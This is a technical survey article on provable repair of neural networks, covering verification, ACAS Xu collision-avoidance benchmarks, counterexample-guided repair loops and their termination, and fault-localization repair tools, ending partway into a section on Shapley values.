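# Provable repair of neural networks

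## What it means to repair a network provably

Provable repair means changing a trained neural network so that it meets a precisely stated requirement, and proving that the changed network meets it. The subject grew out of neural network verification, in which researchers prove that a network has some property or find an input that violates it. When they find a violation, someone has to change the network to fix it, preferably while preserving what the network already does well.

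### Networks and linear regions

Each layer of a feed-forward network multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants called biases, and applies a fixed non-linear function, the activation function, to each result. Training sets the weights and biases. Most verifiers support networks whose activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

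Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, use a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLU neurons:

z₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ − 1,  z₂ = 2x₁ − x₂,  y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂).

For each input, every neuron is either on (positive) or off, and the activation pattern records which neurons are on. All inputs with the same pattern form a linear region. Within a region, each ReLU either always passes its input through unchanged or always outputs zero, so the network computes a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant). The square of possible inputs splits into four such regions.

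| Neurons on | Output y | Largest y in the region |
|---|---|---|
| both | 3x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 3 |
| first only | x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 | 1.5 |
| second only | 2x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

A network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, though far fewer usually occur. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) point out in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* that a weight in such a network affects both the slope of the output within a linear region and the location of the region's borders. Much of the difficulty of repair comes from this coupling, which their decoupled network removes by keeping two copies of the weights.

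### Specifications

A specification consists of a set of inputs and the set of outputs allowed for them. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, write this as a pair (X, Y), and the network N satisfies it if N(x) lies in Y for every x in X. Fu and Li require the output y of their toy network to stay between 0 and 2 on the whole square. The input (0.9, 0.9) is a counterexample because its output is 2.6. The table shows that violations occur only in the region where both neurons are on. The counterexamples are the inputs with 3x₁ + x₂ greater than 3, which form a triangle covering one sixth of the square.

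A pointwise specification covers finitely many inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur took 752 photographs that image classifiers commonly get wrong and required SqueezeNet, a small image network, to label each one correctly. A region specification covers all of the infinitely many inputs in a region. In another of their experiments, the region was the line between a clean image of a handwritten digit and a foggy version of it, and the network had to classify the digit correctly at every density of fog in between.

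A pairwise specification compares the network's outputs on two related inputs. The usual example is global robustness, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, define using two side-by-side copies of the network. Whenever two inputs differ by at most δ in every coordinate, each output may differ by at most ε. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, explain that local robustness, a region specification, needs only one input because the reference image is fixed and its class is known, so one run of the network on a nearby image reveals an error. Without a fixed reference, neither output is wrong on its own, so the counterexample is a pair of inputs. They also note that if any two neighbouring inputs had to receive the same class, a chain of neighbours would force one class on the entire input space. The definition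 above therefore bounds the change in scores instead.

The word "global" covers region and pairwise specifications alike: a claim about all inputs in a region, or about all pairs in it. (Boetius and Leue use it more narrowly, for specifications that span the whole input domain.)

### ACAS Xu

Most repair methods are tested on the same set of networks, built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's horizontal logic began as a table of scores for possible manoeuvres. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the full table needed hundreds of gigabytes, and that a version with fewer entries still needed more than 2 GB, too much for certified avionics hardware. They trained a neural network to approximate the table, which cut the storage by a factor of 1,000.

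The version that verifiers use consists of 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. The five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. A wrong advisory could turn the aircraft towards the intruder, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes, and end in a near mid-air collision.

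Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, and repair papers repeatedly use property 8. It concerns the network for a previous advisory of weak left and 100 seconds to loss of vertical separation. The input set is a five-dimensional box in which the intruder is up to 60,760 feet away, behind and to the right, on a nearly parallel course, and both aircraft fly at 600 to 1,200 feet per second. For every input in the box, the network must either advise clear of conflict or continue to advise weak left. The network violates this property, and Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, took about eleven hours to find a counterexample.

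The networks compress an early prototype of ACAS Xu. Proving a property of one advisory also doesn't prove that flight is safe, because safety depends on the whole sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft responds. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed that closed loop and found it unsafe. The benchmark was nevertheless still in use at this year's verification competition.

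### Verifiers, falsifiers and solvers

A verifier takes a network and a specification and either proves that the specification holds or returns a counterexample. A falsifier only searches for counterexamples. Typically it starts from an input and follows the gradient towards a violation. This is fast, but failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that the specification holds.

Most verifiers rely on general-purpose solvers. A linear program minimizes a linear function subject to linear inequalities, and solvers handle it in polynomial time. The network is affine within a single linear region, so searching for a counterexample there is a linear program if the specification is also linear. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can represent each ReLU's state with a variable that is 0 for off and 1 for on, and the solver searches over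 the combinations. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a logical formula that combines arithmetic statements using "and", "or" and "not", and decides whether any values make it true. Given the formula "x is in the input set and N(x) is outside the output set", it either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists.

A solver may have to split each ReLU into its two cases, and the number of combinations can double with each ReLU. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every network. They tested off-the-shelf solvers on eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks, with four hours for each query. Of the four SMT solvers, two solved none and the other two solved two each, while the mixed-integer solver Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight. It extends the standard algorithm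 for linear programs to handle ReLUs directly, and splits them only when necessary.

Verifiers have improved greatly since. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN took first place. It uses bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, limits that the network's values cannot exceed on the whole input region. Where the limits are too loose to determine whether the property holds, it divides the problem and tries again. However, many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, whereas a computer runs the network with rounding, and the competition had to create a separate category for counterexamples that violate a property only if one allows a tolerance of 0.0001.

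### The repair problem

Boetius and colleagues state repair as an optimisation problem. Let θ stand for all the weights and biases, let J(θ) measure the damage to the network, and let s be a function of the output that is zero or more exactly when the output is allowed. The problem is then:

minimise J(θ) subject to s(N_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in X.

The damage J may be the training loss or the distance between the new weights and the old, commonly measured with the l1 or l-infinity norm. The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes of all the weights, and minimising it tends to give a repair that changes few of them. The l-infinity norm takes the largest single change, and minimising it tends to spread small changes over many weights. The same scheme covers methods that add a small network instead of altering weights, with J measuring how much the output changes.

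Suppose that only the last layer of the toy network may change, so that y = a·ReLU(z₁) + b·ReLU(z₂), with a and b both 1 at the start. Neither may become negative, because y would then fall below 0 somewhere in the square. With nonnegative a and b, y is a convex function of the input, and a convex function on a square is largest at a corner. At the four corners y equals 0, a, 2b and 2a + b. The requirement on infinitely many inputs therefore reduces to a few linear inequalities, of which the original network violates only 2a + b ≤ 2. A linear program can then find the smallest change that satisfies them all. Under the l1 norm the best repair is a = 0.5 and b = 1, a total change of 0.5. Under the l-infinity norm it is a = b = 2/3, which changes each weight by 1/3.

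Both repairs are provably correct, but both have side effects. The l1 repair lowers the output at the corner (0, 1) from 1 to 0.5, although that output did not need repair. Fu and Li argue more generally that a small change in the weights is a poor proxy for a small change in the function, and that changing even one weight can alter outputs everywhere.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, analyses the general problem of whether there exist weights for which the specification holds on all inputs. Verification also covers all inputs, but its weights are known constants. In repair the weights are unknown, and they multiply values that are also unknown. If the new weights must come from a finite grid, Wurm places the problem in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one step above NP. If they may be any real numbers, his upper bound is a still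 larger class, built on polynomial equations instead of linear ones. He conjectures that both placements are exact but does not prove it. Practical methods solve a narrower problem by changing a single layer or correcting a single region. For instance, *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a basic method that changes only the final classification layer, writes the requirement as constraints and passes them to an existing solver.

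### Why more testing does not help

Testing a network on many inputs until no more errors appear does not prove that none remain. Earlier certification of collision-avoidance logic included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues regard such testing as insufficient for the networks, because any finite set of tests leaves infinitely many inputs unchecked, and a fault may lie among them. In the toy example, a random test hits the faulty triangle one time in six. In five dimensions, with 300 neurons dividing the space, a faulty region can be so thin that no realistic number of samples would land in it.

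Directed search misses fewer violations, but it still misses some. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) compared a strong gradient-based attack with a verifier on 40 ACAS Xu properties known to fail. The attack found violations of 6 properties when started from 10 points and 24 when started from 50, while the verifier found violations of all 40. Someone relying on the 50-point attack would have wrongly concluded that the other 16 properties held.

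Finitely many points can suffice, as the four corners did, but only in company with a proof about what the network does between them.

### What counts as a good repair

Sotoudeh and Thakur set four aims that most later work has kept, sometimes under other names.

- **Efficacy** is the share of the specified inputs or regions that the repaired network handles correctly. For a provable repair it is 100% by definition.
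- **Generalization** is the improvement on inputs that resemble the faulty ones but were not in the specification, such as other foggy digits.
- **Drawdown** is the accuracy lost on inputs unrelated to the fault, and should be low.
- **Efficiency** is the time and computing power that the repair takes.

Drawdown is closely tied to locality, the degree to which a repair leaves outputs unchanged away from the repaired inputs, but a repair can change a network's outputs everywhere without changing its accuracy on a test set. The proof in "provable repair" is a proof of efficacy. Some methods also prove that their change is the smallest of its kind, and a few prove locality, but researchers usually measure generalization and drawdown on a sample after the repair.

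Retraining and fine-tuning, the usual ways to correct a network, guarantee none of the first three aims. Retraining starts over with the original training data plus the inputs the network got wrong. It can take days or weeks, the data may be private or lost, and the new network may have new faults. Fine-tuning continues training from the existing weights on a small set of corrected examples. This takes less computation, but the network tends to lose previously learned behavior that the small set does not cover.

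In Sotoudeh and Thakur's experiments, fine-tuning SqueezeNet corrected all 752 difficult photographs but lowered accuracy on ordinary ones by 13 to 15 percentage points. A gentler variant that stopped early lost no accuracy on ordinary photographs, but it still got only about 19% of the difficult ones right, as before. On the foggy digits, the result depended on the learning rate, the size of each training step. With 50 lines to repair, one setting lowered accuracy on clean digits by 4.7 points and another lowered it by 85.

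Results on ACAS Xu were more mixed. Fine-tuning on points sampled from two-dimensional slices of property 8 generalized very well, correcting all but 216 of 5,466 counterexamples outside the sample. But it also introduced errors on 650 of 5,466 inputs that the network had previously got right, and errors on the sampled points rose from 3 to 181. The experimenters stopped the run after 1,000 passes through the data, when it had still not succeeded. This failure does not show whether a repair exists, because gradient descent might have found one with other settings.

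## From 2010: retraining on counterexamples until a verifier finds none

Fine-tuning on sampled points does not guarantee correct behavior on the inputs between them. The oldest remedy alternates verification with training on the counterexamples the verifier finds. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010) verifies small fully connected networks by replacing each one with an abstraction, a simpler model written as combinations of linear constraints. The abstraction allows everything the network can do, so if the abstraction is safe, the network is safe too. But an abstraction can violate the specification at a point where the real network obeys it, and such a spurious counterexample calls for a finer abstraction. Boetius and colleagues list this work among the repair methods that add counterexamples to the training set.

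Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, sketched a similar loop for ReLU networks. They could split a two-dimensional slice of the input space into linear regions and compute exactly which inputs in the slice violated the specification. The loop would add some of those inputs to the training set, resume gradient descent and repeat. They set the idea aside because they considered it inefficient and had no guarantee that it would stop, and they looked for a way to calculate the weight changes directly. Other researchers kept the loop and worked on its components.

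### The loop

Boetius and colleagues call the general procedure counterexample-guided repair. As before, J(θ) measures the damage to the network, and s is nonnegative exactly when an output is allowed.

1. Start with an empty list of counterexamples.
2. Find weights θ that minimise J(θ) subject to s(N_θ(xᵢ)) ≥ 0 for every counterexample xᵢ on the list.
3. Run the verifier on the new network. If it proves the specification, return the network.
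4. Otherwise add the verifier's counterexample to the list and go back to step 2.

The second step replaces the repair problem's infinitely many constraints with a finite number. Old counterexamples stay on the list so that a later round cannot reintroduce them.

In Fu and Li's toy network, y = a·ReLU(z₁) + b·ReLU(z₂) must stay between 0 and 2 on the unit square. At a = b = 1, the worst violation is at the corner (1, 1), where y = 2a + b = 3. Requiring y ≤ 2 at that corner gives the l1 repair found earlier, a = 0.5 and b = 1, so one counterexample is enough. If the verifier had instead returned (0.9, 0.9), where y = 1.7a + 0.9b = 2.6, the smallest change that corrects this input would lower a to about 0.65. The output at (1, 1) would still be 2.29, so the loop would need another round.

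Methods differ mainly in how they carry out step 2. The simplest methods add each counterexample to the training data with a correct label. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024) objects that someone has to supply those labels, which may mean collecting more data. In 2020, Goldberger and colleagues used a solver to compute the new weights. A third option is to train on the specification, which removes the need for labels.

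### SpecRepair: training with penalties

*SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) took this third route. The tool first turns the specification into the function s. Property 2 of ACAS Xu, for example, requires that when an intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft, "clear of conflict" does not have the highest score, which would make it the least advised option. Here s is the highest of the other four scores minus the score for clear of conflict, so it is negative exactly when the network violates the property. If requirements are joined by "and", s is the minimum of their separate values, and if they are alternatives joined by "or", it is the maximum.

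To remove counterexamples, the tool resumes training with an enlarged loss:

original training loss + Σ μᵢ · max(0, −s(N_θ(xᵢ))).

A counterexample adds to the loss only while the network gets it wrong, and the penalty is proportional to the size of the violation. Each counterexample's penalty weight μᵢ starts at 1. After each round of training, the tool doubles μᵢ for the counterexamples that remain and trains again. The original loss preserves the rest of the network's behaviour. If the training data are unavailable, as they are for ACAS Xu, the tool trains on a random sample of inputs labelled with the original network's outputs.

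SpecRepair's falsifier looks for counterexamples by searching for the lowest value of s with a general-purpose global optimiser. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues found that continuing to the minimum led to more successful repairs than stopping at the first negative value, though it is slower. The tool calls a verifier, ERAN, only when the falsifier finds no counterexample. If ERAN finds one, training resumes. The tool typically calls ERAN only once.

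They compared SpecRepair with three other tools on 36 ACAS Xu repair tasks, with three hours for each. DL2 builds logical constraints into the training loss but has no verifier. nRepair, from *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020), splits the input region into pieces, verifies each piece, and makes a modified copy of the network for each piece that fails. A gate then sends every input to the copy responsible for it. The third tool, the solver-based method of Goldberger and colleagues, ran out of time on every task, so the table omits it. Agreement in the table is the share of sampled inputs on which the repaired network gives the same advisory as the original. The last three columns are medians.

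| Tool | Verified repairs | Agreement with original | Mean change in scores | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 of 36 | 99.5% | 0.1 | 573 s |
| nRepair | 29 of 36 | 87.6% | 1,996 | 10 s |
| DL2 | 3 of 36 | 93.4% | 6.03 | 10,841 s |

nRepair was far faster and repaired one network more, but it altered the scores enormously, because it only tries to get the right class. Dong and colleagues had reported better agreement, 97.51%, over their own 587 tasks, which included image classifiers.

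SpecRepair's median hides one very bad repair among its 28 verified networks. That network gave the original advisory on only 14.5% of inputs, although its scores had moved by just 0.15 on average. Boetius and colleagues later repaired the same original network twice with the same training method. Agreement was again 14.5% when the counterexamples came from SpecRepair's falsifier, but 99.5% when they came from the verifier alone. Both repaired networks provably satisfied property 2, so the proof did not reveal that one of them had lost most of the original policy.

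For images, the specification was that changing each pixel by up to 0.03 must not change the class assigned to a given picture. On a network for handwritten digits (the MNIST data), SpecRepair succeeded in all 100 tasks, nRepair in 84 and DL2 in only 10. SpecRepair lowered the network's accuracy from 97.8% to a median of 96.0%. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues also tried to make 25 pictures safe at once, and three of four attempts succeeded. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, DL2 repaired all 100 cases and SpecRepair 88, although SpecRepair's networks were more accurate (69.6% against 61.8%). Training without a verifier, as DL2 does, can therefore produce a network that later passes verification, but it offers no way to continue if verification fails.

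### Does the loop always end?

Boetius and colleagues prove that if the loop ends, its result is optimal. The verifier has confirmed that the final weights satisfy the full specification. These weights also minimise the damage under a shorter list of constraints, and adding constraints can never lower a minimum, so no other weights that meet the specification can do less damage. If step 2 finds only a local minimum, the result is a local optimum. Gradient descent may not find even a local minimum, so SpecRepair's networks are proven correct but not proven to have minimal damage.

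Whether the loop ends depends on the model. Suppose s(N_θ(x)) is linear in the input x, as it is for linear regression with a linear specification, and the input set is a closed, bounded region with flat sides. Finding the worst violation is then a linear program, whose solution lies at a corner of the region. The region has finitely many corners, so the verifier must eventually return one already on the list. The current weights satisfy the constraint for that corner, so the worst value of s is not negative and the loop stops.

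The same reasoning covers a single ReLU or sigmoid neuron on a box. As one input increases and the others stay fixed, the neuron's output either never falls or never rises. Moving each coordinate of a worst point in turn to an edge of the box, without raising s, therefore leads to a corner. The proof requires the verifier to choose a corner when several points are equally bad, which is easy to arrange. These guarantees are finite but can be very weak, since a five-dimensional box has 32 corners and the box around a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴.

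With an unbounded input set, the loop can run forever. Boetius and colleagues show this with a small network that has one parameter θ and two outputs, ReLU(−θ) and ReLU(θ − x). The outputs must add up to at least 1 for every real number x, and the objective J, which the repair minimizes, is the first output. Setting θ = −1 meets this requirement with J = 1. But J is 0 for any θ ≥ 0, so the loop starts there. The worst counterexamples are then the inputs x ≥ θ, where both outputs are zero. Correcting one of them while keeping J at 0 requires raising θ to at least x + 1, which leaves new counterexamples at larger values of x. Every round therefore moves θ further from the solution at −1. A gradient-based method would fail even sooner, because s is flat around these counterexamples and its gradient gives no direction for changing θ.

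Practical specifications have bounded input sets, and Boetius and colleagues left open whether the loop always terminates for ordinary networks on such sets. The argument about corners fails because the worst violation can lie anywhere inside the region and can move whenever the weights change. Counterexamples also cannot diverge to infinity in a bounded set. Later work has not settled the question. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) applies the loop to learned control policies and repeats that termination is not guaranteed in general. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, still give the lack of such a guarantee as a reason to avoid fine-tuning.

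### Worst counterexamples and arbitrary ones

The positive results assume a verifier that returns the worst violation. Most verifiers stop at the first violation they find, and then the loop can run forever, even for a linear model. Boetius and colleagues prove this with the model N_θ(x) = θ − x on inputs from 0 to 1. The output must never be negative and the loop minimizes J = |θ|, so the correct repair is θ = 1.

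The loop starts at θ = 0. Suppose that in round k the verifier returns x = 1/2 − 1/(k + 2). The first counterexample is 1/6, so θ becomes 1/6, the smallest value that corrects it. The next counterexamples are 1/4, 3/10 and 1/3, and θ takes each of these values in turn. Each point is a counterexample because it is larger than the current θ. But all of them are below 1/2, so θ approaches 1/2 without reaching it, and therefore never reaches 1. If the verifier had returned the worst violation, x = 1, the loop would have ended after one correction.

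A small safety margin also makes the loop terminate in this example. If the loop requires θ − x ≥ 0.0001 at each counterexample, θ grows by more than 0.0001 in every round and reaches 1 within 10,000 rounds. SpecRepair trains with such a margin, which Boetius and colleagues set to 0.0001 in their experiments. This may partly explain why the theoretical failure does not show up in practice, although the argument for one parameter does not carry over directly to a whole network.

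To see how much the choice of counterexample matters, they modified ERAN so that it could either stop at the first violation or continue to the worst. They repaired four kinds of network with each version:

- 50 tasks on a digit classifier, each covering the surroundings of 25 images;
- 34 ACAS Xu networks that violate property 2;
- 100 tasks on a 20-neuron network that predicts whether two particles will collide;
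- 50 small networks from database indexes, which predict roughly where in a sorted list a key is stored.

The table, from Boetius and colleagues, gives the percentage of tasks on which each version did better. Runtimes within 30 seconds of each other count as ties, and some totals are below 100% because some repairs failed.

| Networks | Less runtime: worst / first found / tie | Fewer rounds: worst / first found / tie |
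|---|---|---|
| Digits | 6 / 86 / 8 | 56 / 20 / 24 |
| ACAS Xu | 0 / 97 / 3 | 79 / 18 / 3 |
| Particles | 9 / 10 / 74 | 56 / 28 / 9 |
| Database index | 0 / 0 / 92 | 0 / 0 / 92 |

Training on the worst violations usually reduces the number of rounds, as the theory would suggest, but finding them takes more time than it saves. On ACAS Xu, every repair succeeded within three hours without the search for worst violations, compared with 82.5% with it. The accuracy of the repaired networks hardly differed. Some repairs failed because time ran out or because training could not remove the counterexamples, but no run showed the endless growth in rounds that occurs in the θ − x example.

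A falsifier can save more time if it suits the network. On the digit classifier, a gradient-based attack found counterexamples ten times faster than the verifier, and often worse ones. Running the attack before the verifier was the fastest repair method on 70% of the tasks, while using the verifier alone was fastest on 26%. On ACAS Xu, the same attack generally found no counterexamples, although all 34 networks had them. SpecRepair's own falsifier worked there and was also about ten times faster than the verifier. Repair as a whole sped up much less, because the falsifier's counterexamples sometimes led to more rounds or made the final verification slower.

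### Linear regression: dropping the loop

For linear models, the theory led to a better method. In the second stage of the database indexes, a linear regression model predicts the exact position of a key. Its specification limits the error to 100 or 150 positions, including for keys that fall between the stored ones. Each property covers an interval of keys, and a straight line is furthest off at one end of an interval. Checking the two endpoints is therefore enough, so one can write down every constraint at the start. The training loss is a sum of squares, so the repair problem becomes a quadratic program (minimising a quadratic function under linear constraints). A standard solver either finds the best repair or proves that none exists.

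Boetius and colleagues compared this with SpecRepair and Ouroboros on 100 models. Tan and colleagues built Ouroboros for such indexes in 2021. It adds counterexamples to the training data and refits the line by least squares.

| Method | Success, error bound 100 | Success, error bound 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic programming | 72% | 97% |
| SpecRepair | 58% | 94% |
| Ouroboros | 30% | 77% |

The quadratic program is exact, so the 28% of models it could not repair at the tighter bound have no repair, apart from borderline cases that its small numerical margin rules out. Ouroboros missed more than half of the possible repairs. Adding a data point pulls a least-squares line towards that point but doesn't force the line to come within the bound, as a constraint would. The comparison is a little unfair to the two loops, since the experimenters allowed SpecRepair only two rounds and Ouroboros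 only five, and had to rebuild Ouroboros because its code was not public.

### What the last verification proves

The proof comes entirely from the final call to the verifier. If that call succeeds, the network meets the specification on every input in the set, regardless of the loss or shortcuts used in training. The proof covers only the stated property, as the network with 14.5% agreement shows, and it is subject to the rounding errors that affect verification generally.

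A loop that stops early leaves no such proof. If the last call returned a counterexample that training has not yet removed, the network is known to be faulty. If the falsifier found nothing and the verifier stopped without an answer, the network may or may not be correct. This happened with ERAN on two of SpecRepair's ACAS Xu tasks. A long list of corrected counterexamples does not show that a network is nearly safe either. In the θ − x example, when the tenth counterexample is found, it violates the specification by less than 0.01, but the output is still negative on 59% of the inputs.

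### Training on whole regions

Training on entire regions is one way to avoid depending on single points. Lin, Zhu and colleagues did this in *ART* (abstraction refinement-guided training, 2020). Their program divides the input set into pieces and computes bounds on the network's outputs over each piece. It adds the distance between those bounds and the allowed outputs to the training loss. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits the piece and continues. If this part of the loss reaches zero, the bounds prove the specification, and no separate verifier is needed. But gradient descent may never bring it to zero, so ART does not guarantee success either.

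ReachECO, a recent method by Kresse and colleagues, guarantees termination by restricting the kind of network it repairs. It works on controllers, which repeatedly choose an action as a vehicle or robot moves, and requires that they divide the possible states into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. A controller's faulty decision may come long before the accident. For example, a car that is about to hit an obstacle may already be going too fast to brake. ReachECO computes step by step which states the system can reach. When it reaches an unsafe state, it looks for other actions that would avoid it. If there are none, it goes back one step and tries to change an earlier action. A solver then chooses one action per cell that satisfies all the corrections found so far. Because there are finitely many cells and actions and the simulated motion has a fixed time limit, the search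 must end, though it may return "unknown".

For comparison, Kresse and colleagues ran the older loop, which alternates a verifier with fine-tuning, on a cruise-control task. They gave every method the set of states from which a crash is unavoidable. The loop produced a certified controller in about 25 seconds, but by their measure it changed 97% of the controller's behaviour. ReachECO took 2 seconds and changed 8%. On standard ReLU controllers, which ReachECO does not handle, the loop averaged nearly half an hour and changed 48%.

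ReachECO can also repair faults that may not exist. In another task, a simulated car drove safely in all 1,000 test runs, but the analysis could not certify its controller until ReachECO changed the action in 39 cells. Some of those cells cover states that the test runs almost never visited. The controller may make rare errors there that the tests missed, or the analysis may have overestimated where the car could go. In the second case, the errors would be spurious counterexamples like those in the 2010 work.

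## From 2019: finding the neurons and weights responsible for a fault

Training on counterexamples usually adjusts every weight in a network. Other methods use fault localization, a software debugging technique in which a programmer looks for the lines of code behind an error before changing anything. These methods score neurons or weights by their responsibility for the wrong outputs, then change only the highest-scoring ones. This leaves far fewer new values to search for, and researchers hope that it also does less damage to the network's other behaviour. Most of these methods do not prove that their repairs are correct.

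### Arachne: gradient and forward impact

Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced Arachne, a tool that repairs image classifiers by changing a few weights in the last layer. Searching over all the weights at once would be very expensive, as *NeuRecover* (2022) points out, because a network has tens of thousands of them or more. Arachne therefore gives each last-layer weight two scores:

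- the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight, which measures how quickly the error changes when the weight changes;
- the forward impact, which is the weight multiplied by the output of the neuron it comes from.

In Fu and Li's toy network, y = a·ReLU(z₁) + b·ReLU(z₂) must not exceed 2, and a = b = 1. At the input (0.9, 0.9) the two neurons output 1.7 and 0.9, so y = 2.6. If the loss is the excess over 2, its gradient is 1.7 for a and 0.9 for b, and the forward impacts are the same. Weight a scores higher on both measures, so Arachne would change only a. If b were 2, its forward impact would rise to 1.8 while its gradient stayed at 0.9. Neither weight would then score higher on both measures, so Arachne would select both for repair.

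Particle swarm optimisation then finds new values for the chosen weights. It starts with 100 random settings of these weights and repeatedly moves each one towards the best setting on its own path so far and the best reached by any of the 100. A setting scores well if it corrects the answers on the faulty inputs and preserves those on 200 inputs that the network already got right.

Sohn and colleagues stopped training three classifiers early so that they would still have faults. Given a single misclassified image, Arachne corrected it in 20% of runs on pictures of clothing, 63% on German traffic signs and 37% on CIFAR10. In another experiment, they gave it five images of the most common CIFAR10 error, cats misclassified as dogs. The repairs reduced that error by 27.5% on the training data and 21.3% on the test data, but the network then misclassified more dogs as cats, and its overall accuracy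 hardly changed.

For the second most common CIFAR10 error, retraining on the chosen images corrected 75% of them, while Arachne corrected 44%. But only 20% of the retraining runs corrected an image without breaking any of the 200 good ones, compared with 80% of Arachne's runs.

### Activation patterns and constraint solving

*NNrepair* (2021) computes the new weights with a constraint solver. It can repair a layer in the middle of the network, using a tool called Prophecy to work out what that layer should output. For each of many inputs, Prophecy records which neurons in the layer are on. It then trains a decision tree to predict the network's answer from those records. Each path through the tree gives a rule, for example that the answer is 1 whenever one particular neuron is on and another is off. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) describe the current version of Prophecy.

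Such a rule may hold only on the recorded data, so Prophecy can pass it to a verifier, Marabou, along with a box around the inputs that support the rule. On a small digit classifier, Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. For a rule about the digit 2, it proved that the classifier would not answer with six of the other nine digits, but ran out of time on the remaining three.

NNrepair uses these rules as its target. It identifies suspicious neurons and incoming weights and adds an unknown correction δ to each. It then runs the network on correct and faulty examples, treating δ as a symbol. In the toy network, the faulty input (0.9, 0.9) gives the constraint 1.7(1 + δ) + 0.9 ≤ 2, so δ must be at most about −0.35. The solver looks for corrections that satisfy the constraints from all the examples at once. This produces a set of "expert" networks, each more accurate on one class.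 But the constraints cover only the examples, so the toy network would still exceed its limit at the corner (1, 1).

### Interventions

A neuron may be unusually active whenever the network makes an error but not contribute to it. *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (2025) argues that repairs based on such correlations often fail to generalize. The alternative is to intervene by setting the neuron to a chosen value, letting the rest of the network compute as usual, and measuring how the output changes. CARE, the tool introduced in *Causality-based Neural Network Repair* (2022), ranks neurons by this causal effect and then adjusts their weights by particle swarm optimisation.

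Setting the toy network's first neuron to 0 at (0.9, 0.9) lowers y from 2.6 to 0.9. Setting the second to 0 instead lowers it to 1.7. Either change removes the violation, so a causal test may not identify a single neuron as responsible.

VeRe, a later tool, ranks the neurons using techniques from verification. It computes linear bounds on how the output can change as a neuron's value varies, instead of testing a few sampled values. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) say that VeRe locates faults more precisely when data are scarce. But VeRe uses these bounds to guide the repair, and does not certify the repaired network.

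### DeepProv: editing activations

*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) edits neurons' outputs while the network runs, without changing the weights. It mainly addresses adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. For every input, DeepProv builds a provenance graph, whose nodes are the active neurons and whose edges are the weights between them. It compares how often and how strongly each neuron fires on clean and adversarial inputs. It also trains a second network to distinguish the graphs of clean inputs from those of adversarial inputs, and identifies the nodes that this network relies on most.

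DeepProv switches off neurons that fire only on adversarial inputs and moves other influential neurons towards their usual values on clean inputs. It tests these changes and keeps those that raise accuracy under attack more than they lower it on clean data. In some cases, switching off a single neuron raised accuracy under attack by 20%.

The table gives a digit classifier's percentage accuracy after repairs based on different attacks. FGSM alters the image in one step along the gradient, while PGD and APGD-DLR take many steps. SPSA estimates the gradient from the network's outputs alone.

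| Repair based on | Under FGSM | Under PGD | Under APGD-DLR | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no repair | 5.9 | 3.5 | 40.6 | 97.7 |
| FGSM | 73.1 | 73.8 | 50.3 | 97.1 |
| APGD-DLR | 9.2 | 6.2 | 62.8 | 97.5 |
| SPSA | 71.2 | 72.5 | 25.2 | 95.9 |

Some repairs also work very well against other attacks, but the one based on SPSA made the network considerably worse against APGD-DLR. On a larger network, ResNet18, Ben Hmida and colleagues had to add a detector so that the edits applied only to suspicious inputs. Accuracy under FGSM rose from 11% to 65%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 88% to 84%. An attacker who can evade the detector would face the original, unrepaired network.

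### Shapley values and derivative-free search

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its players. As the players join one at a time, each adds some amount to the total. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders of joining.

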